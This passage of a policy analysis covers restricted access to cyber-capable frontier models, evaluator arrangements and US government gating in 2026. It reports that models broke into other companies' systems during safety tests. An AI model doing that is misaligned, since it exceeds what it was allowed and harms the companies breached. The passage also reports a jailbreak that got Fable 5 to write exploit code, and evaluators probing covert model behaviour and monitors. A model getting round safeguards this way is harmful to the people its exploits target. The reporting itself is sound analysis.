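| Date in 2026 | Change | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| Early June | Anthropic selects about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries | – |
| June | Partners get Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, a version with more safeguards | – |
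| August | Business customers can run Mythos 5 inside a security product | Standard usage rates |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 replace the earlier versions | $10 / $50 |
| October | Security professionals can apply under published criteria | – |
| November | Mythos 5.2 becomes the current restricted model | $8 / $40 |

The June group included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a rough criterion for choosing them: for most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before using the model.

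Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work on risky cybersecurity and biology requests. A trusted partner therefore gets permission to make those requests, not a more capable model. The permission makes little difference for most other work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, for example, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

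In August Anthropic added a form of access in which customers never send the model a prompt, so an attacker posing as a customer would have no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how this works in Claude Security, its scanning product. The customer selects code, Mythos 5 searches it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic said it was working with other security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

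### The application process

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The table gives the main conditions from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
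| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

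Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

Approval covers only independent research and work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which clients can prompt the model themselves.

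Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, although Anthropic says most critical infrastructure organizations working on defense don't need that level. A new applicant must show it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. If the early members don't have to meet the same requirements, their selection in April and June gave them a lasting advantage over later applicants.

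### OpenAI's Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI also limited its cybersecurity model GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. It then released GPT-5.5-Cyber on a limited basis through its Daybreak initiative. That model's abilities were reportedly similar to those of Mythos.

Leicht addresses readers who had hoped OpenAI would follow its usual practice and release that model more widely. Leicht takes Daybreak as evidence that Glasswing was neither a fluke nor marketing by a company that talks a lot about danger. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a closed list could also be good marketing for OpenAI.

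OpenAI has its own vetting program, Trusted Access for Cyber. The security company Escape announced its admission to this program and to Anthropic's on consecutive days. Escape said both programs address the same problem: a researcher who asks a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable is asking for an attack, even if the researcher wants to fix it. Firms admitted to both programs can compare two suppliers, so neither developer alone decides whether they get a strong model.

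### Countries, owners and identity checks

Vetting is stricter for some nationalities than for others. Anthropic can ban accounts that people try to use from countries it doesn't serve, according to Blockport. A company can easily avoid a location rule by opening a subsidiary in a permitted country. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore also barred companies more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the subsidiary operates.

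Besides preventing attacks, access rules can protect developers against copying and theft. Leicht argues that distillation gives developers a strong commercial reason to check customers' identities and restrict foreign access, because they can't recover the cost of a model if a competitor reproduces its abilities within six months. Developers may also hesitate to run their models in countries with poorly protected data centers, where someone could steal the weights.

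Allied countries gained access gradually. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the new users. Later that month, a US export order halted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the government lifted the order, Mythos 5 went first to US organizations. Foreign partners had to wait for further coordination between Anthropic and the government.

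### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need a different kind of privileged access because they inspect how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, including unreleased ones. The developer benefits if these evaluators find problems it missed and if the public trusts their conclusions. That trust depends on whether they may publish unfavorable findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News'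 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would see less but could publish without its approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest level of access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

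OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 were narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four "embedded assessors" will examine:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
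- METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish its findings.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but not merely because it is unflattering.

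Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

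Narrow access can still produce useful findings. METR reports that, before the November agreements, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But a developer that chooses its evaluators can decline to invite them back, so evaluators have a reason to be careful about what they publish. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, but that doesn't remove this pressure.

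### Three explanations for a closed list

Developers say they restrict access to their strongest models for safety. They may also lack the chips to serve everyone, or expect to gain commercially from choosing their customers. Each reason would tend to produce a different kind of access program.

| | Safety | Shortage of chips | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Defenders of widely used software, including competitors and groups that can't pay | Customers who pay the most for each hour of chip time | Large customers, investors and suppliers, but not competitors |
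| Price | Low enough for defenders to use the model heavily | High, with few free credits | High, or low at first to win customers |
| Criteria | Published, apart from details that would help impostors | A queue or a usage quota, open to anyone | Unpublished, so that the developer can bargain |
| When access widens | When safeguards work, or others release comparable models | When new chips arrive | When exclusivity earns less than wider sales |

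Anthropic may have chosen the launch partners for Mythos for safety reasons, but a company choosing for commercial reasons might have drawn up much the same list. The partners maintain operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that billions of people use, and Google and Microsoft also develop competing models. Both facts fit the safety explanation. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, and Amazon and Google have also invested in the company and rent chips to it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got to use Mythos while smaller security companies waited.

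The June additions are better evidence that safety guided Anthropic's choice of users, because water suppliers and nonprofit software maintainers are unlikely to be its most profitable customers. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) points out that the expansion came a day after Anthropic disclosed its filing for a stock market listing. Good publicity was valuable then, but an expansion this large takes more than a day to prepare, and Anthropic described several weeks of collaboration beforehand.

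The launch price is consistent with a shortage of compute. Tunguz (2026), an investor, attributed the short list of users to both capacity and security. At the time, renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. The free credits seem to be only weak evidence against a shortage. Even at list price, they were worth $100 million, less than 2% of the $6 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in the second quarter.

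The price per token fell by 68% between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, while the number of eligible users grew. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists the same price for Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1, so vetted users apparently paid nothing extra for access. A seller trying to profit directly from exclusivity would have charged more. Any commercial gain more likely came from reputation, customer loyalty or sales of other products.

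The release of Fable 5 is the strongest evidence that a chip shortage isn't why Mythos has stayed restricted. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the same request should need about as many chips on either. Once Anthropic was selling Fable to the public, keeping Mythos closed saved little compute. A shortage also doesn't explain the limits of 75 and 25 users well. One person can run many AI agents at once, so a developer trying to save chips would limit tokens. Limiting the number of users makes more sense if the developer is worried that one of them might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

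In April Anthropic published only a general description of the organizations it had chosen. This left it free to favor whomever it liked, as the commercial explanation predicts, but a company in a hurry to get flaws repaired might also have published no detailed criteria. By October it had published detailed requirements and opened the lowest access level to individuals. These changes make favoritism harder at the two lower levels, but less so at the top level, where applicants face an individual review with no deadline.

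Anthropic wrote in early June that a general release would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 within ten days. Either the safeguards were nearly ready or Anthropic had accepted weaker ones than its statement implied. Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards, which prompted the export order. The release therefore supports the safety explanation less than Anthropic's account suggests. Competition may have sped up the release, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

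### Whether early access led to repairs

If the closed list was meant to give defenders a head start, it should have led to repairs. The best public record covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. As of November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 629, or 12% of those reported.

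VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compared this with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which puts the share fixed at about 4%. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject.

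Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the two counts measure different things. The 629 includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 comes from the status of entries in the ledger.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's figure rose by only 15 between early September and early November. Anthropic's rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 repairs that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted on the dashboard in September. Repairs had not stalled by Anthropic's count, but by either count most of the reported flaws still had no known repair.

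Some reports were also less valuable than they first appeared. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine awaited a decision.

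Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment, but it had already addressed the low number of patches. In May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave three reasons: many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, some patches went uncounted because maintainers didn't announce them, and maintainers already had too much work. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic said its own capacity to check findings was also a bottleneck. It now lets maintainers request unchecked reports, which arrive sooner but leave volunteers with more of the checking.

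None of these counts includes the flaws that partners found and repaired in their own software, although that work was the main reason for giving them access. The evidence about that work is more favorable, but most of it reaches the public through Anthropic. Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

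Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast because they were repairing their own code. Open-source projects might have benefited more from having more people to check and repair flaws than from earlier access to Mythos.

### Where the explanations overlap

All three motives could have influenced Anthropic during the first two months, when chips were scarce, it lacked safeguards it considered adequate, and a short list of famous partners brought it publicity. Leicht argues that security concerns and scarce compute reinforce each other, because a developer that can't serve everyone gives up less revenue by excluding risky customers. If so, it makes little sense to ask which was the real motive, because Anthropic might still have restricted access if either had been absent.

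The limits on security products are just as hard to interpret, because either an honest safety policy or an attempt to protect Anthropic's own scanning product could lead to them. Letting a client see only a list of flaws and repairs keeps attackers away from the model, but it also restricts what other security companies can build. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, had Mythos 5 before most of its competitors did.

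A comparable release from a competitor wouldn't settle why Anthropic restricts access either. If attackers and customers could get similar abilities elsewhere, a closed list would protect fewer people and also be worth less to Anthropic, so it would have reason to open access whichever motive it had. The applications it rejected would be more informative, especially if it turned away companies that met the published criteria and also competed with Anthropic or its investors. Records of unused chip capacity from April and May would help show whether it could have served more customers then. Anthropic hasn't published the rejected applications or the capacity records.

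## How governments became a second gate

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. By late June, it needed US government approval before any of its partners could use the successor, Mythos 5.

US officials had tested unreleased models before. Anthropic and OpenAI had had agreements with the government since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed similar ones in early May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The purpose of these agreements was to find out what a model could do. From June onward, the government also influenced who could use a model and when.

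### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build two things.

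One was a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model's size, cost and general ability matter only as far as they affect its skill at cyberattacks. Outsiders can't see the threshold.

The other was a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

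- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to select those partners

The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, the public would get it two months after the government.

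The order gives almost no criteria for choosing partners, beyond promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover what happens if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. Government involvement could narrow access, but it could also extend it to organizations that developers would rarely have put on their first lists. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

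Two clauses limit the order's legal force. The first states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The second states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off a partner list can't use the order to challenge the decision. But the first clause applies only to its own section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

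### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick's letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

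Anthropic already had rules about customers' locations and owners, but these couldn't establish the nationality of the person using an account, since an office in Ohio may employ people from a dozen countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

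Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 no longer required a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

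Anthropic made several commitments to the government in the same announcement. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give selected agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These commitments gave the government privileged access to compute as well as to models. Anthropic described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much it conceded to get the controls lifted.

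### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the directive, said the company would comply but disputed the government's reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws.

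In later tests by Anthropic, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop a foreign attacker from doing what the report described.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a lot of revenue at stake. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and the exploit code came up later, in its June 30 account. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and officials may have worried that the same technique would work on more dangerous ones. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested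 both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards before June 12, the judgment of the department's own experts would have been a reason for caution about the directive, but Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI ran its tests.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It believes no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards). It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would stop across the industry.

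It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would give officials a firmer basis for action than a verbal description of a jailbreak. But the companies drafting the scale develop or sell the models it would apply to, so they have an interest in a high threshold for recalls.

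Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This power would be stronger than anything in the June 2 order because developers couldn't opt out. The process would also give them a known standard to meet and grounds to contest a decision. Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI support some regulation partly because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would let the government block releases.

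### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and began the preview on June 26, with 20 partners planned at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would give it more power than receiving a list of names. Altman's public comments fit the memo better than OpenAI's published description. He called extensive safety testing reasonable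 but added, as TechCentral reported, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI had some reasons of its own for caution. The strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, though it had not produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model. But it had planned an open launch, and it objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, saying the process kept the model from developers, businesses and security workers. It agreed to the preview because it saw this as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

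The government cleared the wider release on July 8, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Because OpenAI didn't name the preview partners, outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected anyone or what the approved companies had in common.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them, and uncoordinated scans can make this worse. If three companies scan the same open-source program, the volunteers who maintain it may receive three reports of one flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports, verify them, decide which are most urgent and distribute the repairs. The Treasury runs it with the Department of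 Homeland Security and the Department of War.

The White House's launch announcement (2026) did not mention approving anyone's access to a model. But that same week, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One of them said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treats the official's reply as contradicted by events.

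The two accounts could both be true, because the official denied that the government approves releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about lists of partners for models that were not on general release. Later evidence partly supports the sources, as Anthropic now works with the US government to review every application for its highest level of cybersecurity access. It has described no such review for the two lower levels, so either the government's role is narrower than the sources expected or Anthropic has not disclosed all of it.

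### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the August 1 deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies sent people to Washington on August 4 to review the framework, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

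Only a few people have seen the White House AI framework, and the administration has generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. These companies can't easily judge whether their next model will be covered or how long a review might take, so it's hard for them to promise customers a launch date. The uncertainty is worse for developers of open-weight models, because they can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards after release because the model ran on servers it controlled. Critics therefore fear that Washington is quietly deciding which companies get a head start, Nolan (2026) wrote.

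In a September letter, 28 organizations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) says the government may have to withhold some parts for national security but should publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. The organizations also argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework and documents on the legal authority behind it.

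Developers are using the process in the meantime. Altman said in early September that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company classed as having a critical level of cyber capability. He said the review wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

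At the end of September, the administration also agreed to a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration set on December 3. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for keeping its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have reviewed its compliance. These commitments cover how companies supervise their own models and don't settle who may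 use a model or how officials choose partners.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration justifies early access mainly on security grounds. A model that finds flaws quickly helps whoever gets it first, so officials want government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to have time to repair their systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose in similar terms, and also as keeping the United States ahead in AI. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an adversary could learn which abilities US officials fear most.

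Events after the order strengthened the general case for oversight. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. These incidents support reviews before release less strongly than they support oversight in general, because a model can do such damage while its developer is still testing it. The controls in the September accord address that problem more directly.

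*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, argues instead that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center, a liberal think tank that also signed the coalition letter, accepts that no single measure amounts to licensing. But it argues that the government now sets the standards for a new model, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. Companies comply, it says, because they saw what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could use this power to help political allies. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

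OpenAI's behavior fits this argument. It said publicly that it disliked the request to limit GPT-5.6, but agreed to it within two weeks of the directive. But a company that wants government contracts, or expects to need the government's goodwill, might have agreed even without the threat. The best evidence would come from a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway, but no such case is on the public record. If the government did nothing in response, the process would look voluntary, and if Commerce imposed export controls without a strong technical reason, it would look like licensing.

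The treatment of Anthropic is harder to fit into either account. The Center for American Progress describes the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of War, which had designated it a "supply chain risk". But the directive seems a poor example of punishment for skipping a review, because Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The directive also shows that taking part in a review gives a developer little protection.

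A formal license would at least offer more certainty, since the holder normally knows what it permits and on what grounds the government can revoke it. American developers now accept delays similar to those of a licensing system without that certainty. The Commerce Department can restrict Fable 5 again when it considers this appropriate, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a published statute that lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI considers this contrast more important than the fact that a government wants access, since other governments want it too. But the EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, and developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

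### How controlling chips differs from controlling a model

US export controls on AI began with chips, and the department that imposed them later used a similar legal tool on Anthropic's models. But chips have to be physically shipped, while users of an online model receive only its answers.

| | Chips | Model served online | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user receives | A machine | Answers to requests | A copy of the model |
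| When a government can refuse | Before delivery | At any time | Before release |
| Who carries out the refusal | Exporters and customs officers | The developer or its cloud partner | The developer, until it publishes the file |
| Effect of a later ban | New deliveries stop, but buyers keep their chips | Use can stop within hours | Existing copies keep working |
| Common ways around it | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | False identities, or another model | Downloading an existing copy |

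A seller needs a US license to sell Nvidia's H200 to a customer in China. Officials can consider the buyer, the quantity and the effect on American supply before any chips leave, but they have little control over who uses the chips after they arrive. Controls on shipments also do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, which suggests that this gap is large.

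To restrict an online model, officials have to regulate which people use it. The June 12 directive relied on the US concept of a deemed export, in which giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. That is why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and business customers may need to check the nationality of individual users if the government uses this power again. Anthropic complied the day it received the directive, and Commerce withdrew it 18 days later, so courts had little time to consider whether a model's answers are technology that a company can export.

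On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. Such a rule would keep the model under Chinese control while letting its developer earn money from foreign customers. The American directive, by contrast, blocked foreign customers even though the weights stayed with Anthropic.

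The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so the weights of Kimi K3 should be exempt. Restricting them now would achieve little anyway. Future open-weight models could still be covered. The draft promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still refuse a license. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

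Both governments have more power over a new model than over an old one. An American official can cut off access to an online model at any time, but once a comparable open model comes out, users can switch to it. In July, when Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose the AI race by burdening its own companies with rules that other countries would not follow.

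### What the June order meant for allies

The June 12 directive made no exception for allied countries. A British hospital or a Japanese bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it with almost no notice. American customers lost it too, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. When the government began to restore Mythos 5 on June 26, it approved only US organizations, which made the allies' disadvantage clearer.

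The timing was especially awkward for Europe. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly joined Project Glasswing in early June. On July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, a European Commission spokesperson was still hoping to "intensify" talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and said the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Only a week earlier, European governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, with no guarantee that they could use the best American models built with those supplies.

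Allied leaders had little say in the decision. Several of them met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help design such controls rather than have them imposed.

An ally that wants to avoid another sudden cutoff can build its own models, use open-weight ones or seek firmer promises from American companies. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's computing infrastructure and develop more AI tools there. A group of British companies, including the defense contractor BAE Systems, plans to build what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring complete independence. They would still need chips and other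 equipment from a small number of foreign suppliers.

Open weights offer better protection against a cutoff, at least once a government has downloaded the model. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI expects US restrictions to make such choices more attractive, particularly in developing countries. But users may have to accept a weaker model, and they still need the chips to run it.

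Contracts offer less protection. Microsoft has promised European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend services there. But a lawsuit takes time, and an export order can take effect immediately. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but still switched off both models the same day.

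## Rent-seeking and the cost of competing for a privilege

When a developer or a government decides who gets a model early, companies have a reason to spend money to be chosen. They might hire lobbyists, open an office in Washington or collect certificates. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain or keep a privilege instead of producing something. The theory, which four American economists developed between 1967 and 1975, predicts that companies may together spend almost as much on winning a privilege as it is worth.

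### The hidden cost of a monopoly

Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) started from the puzzle that economists normally deplore monopolies and tariffs, yet many studies had found that these did very little damage. The estimated losses in a table Tullock reproduced in a later paper range from 0.0075% to 1% of national output.

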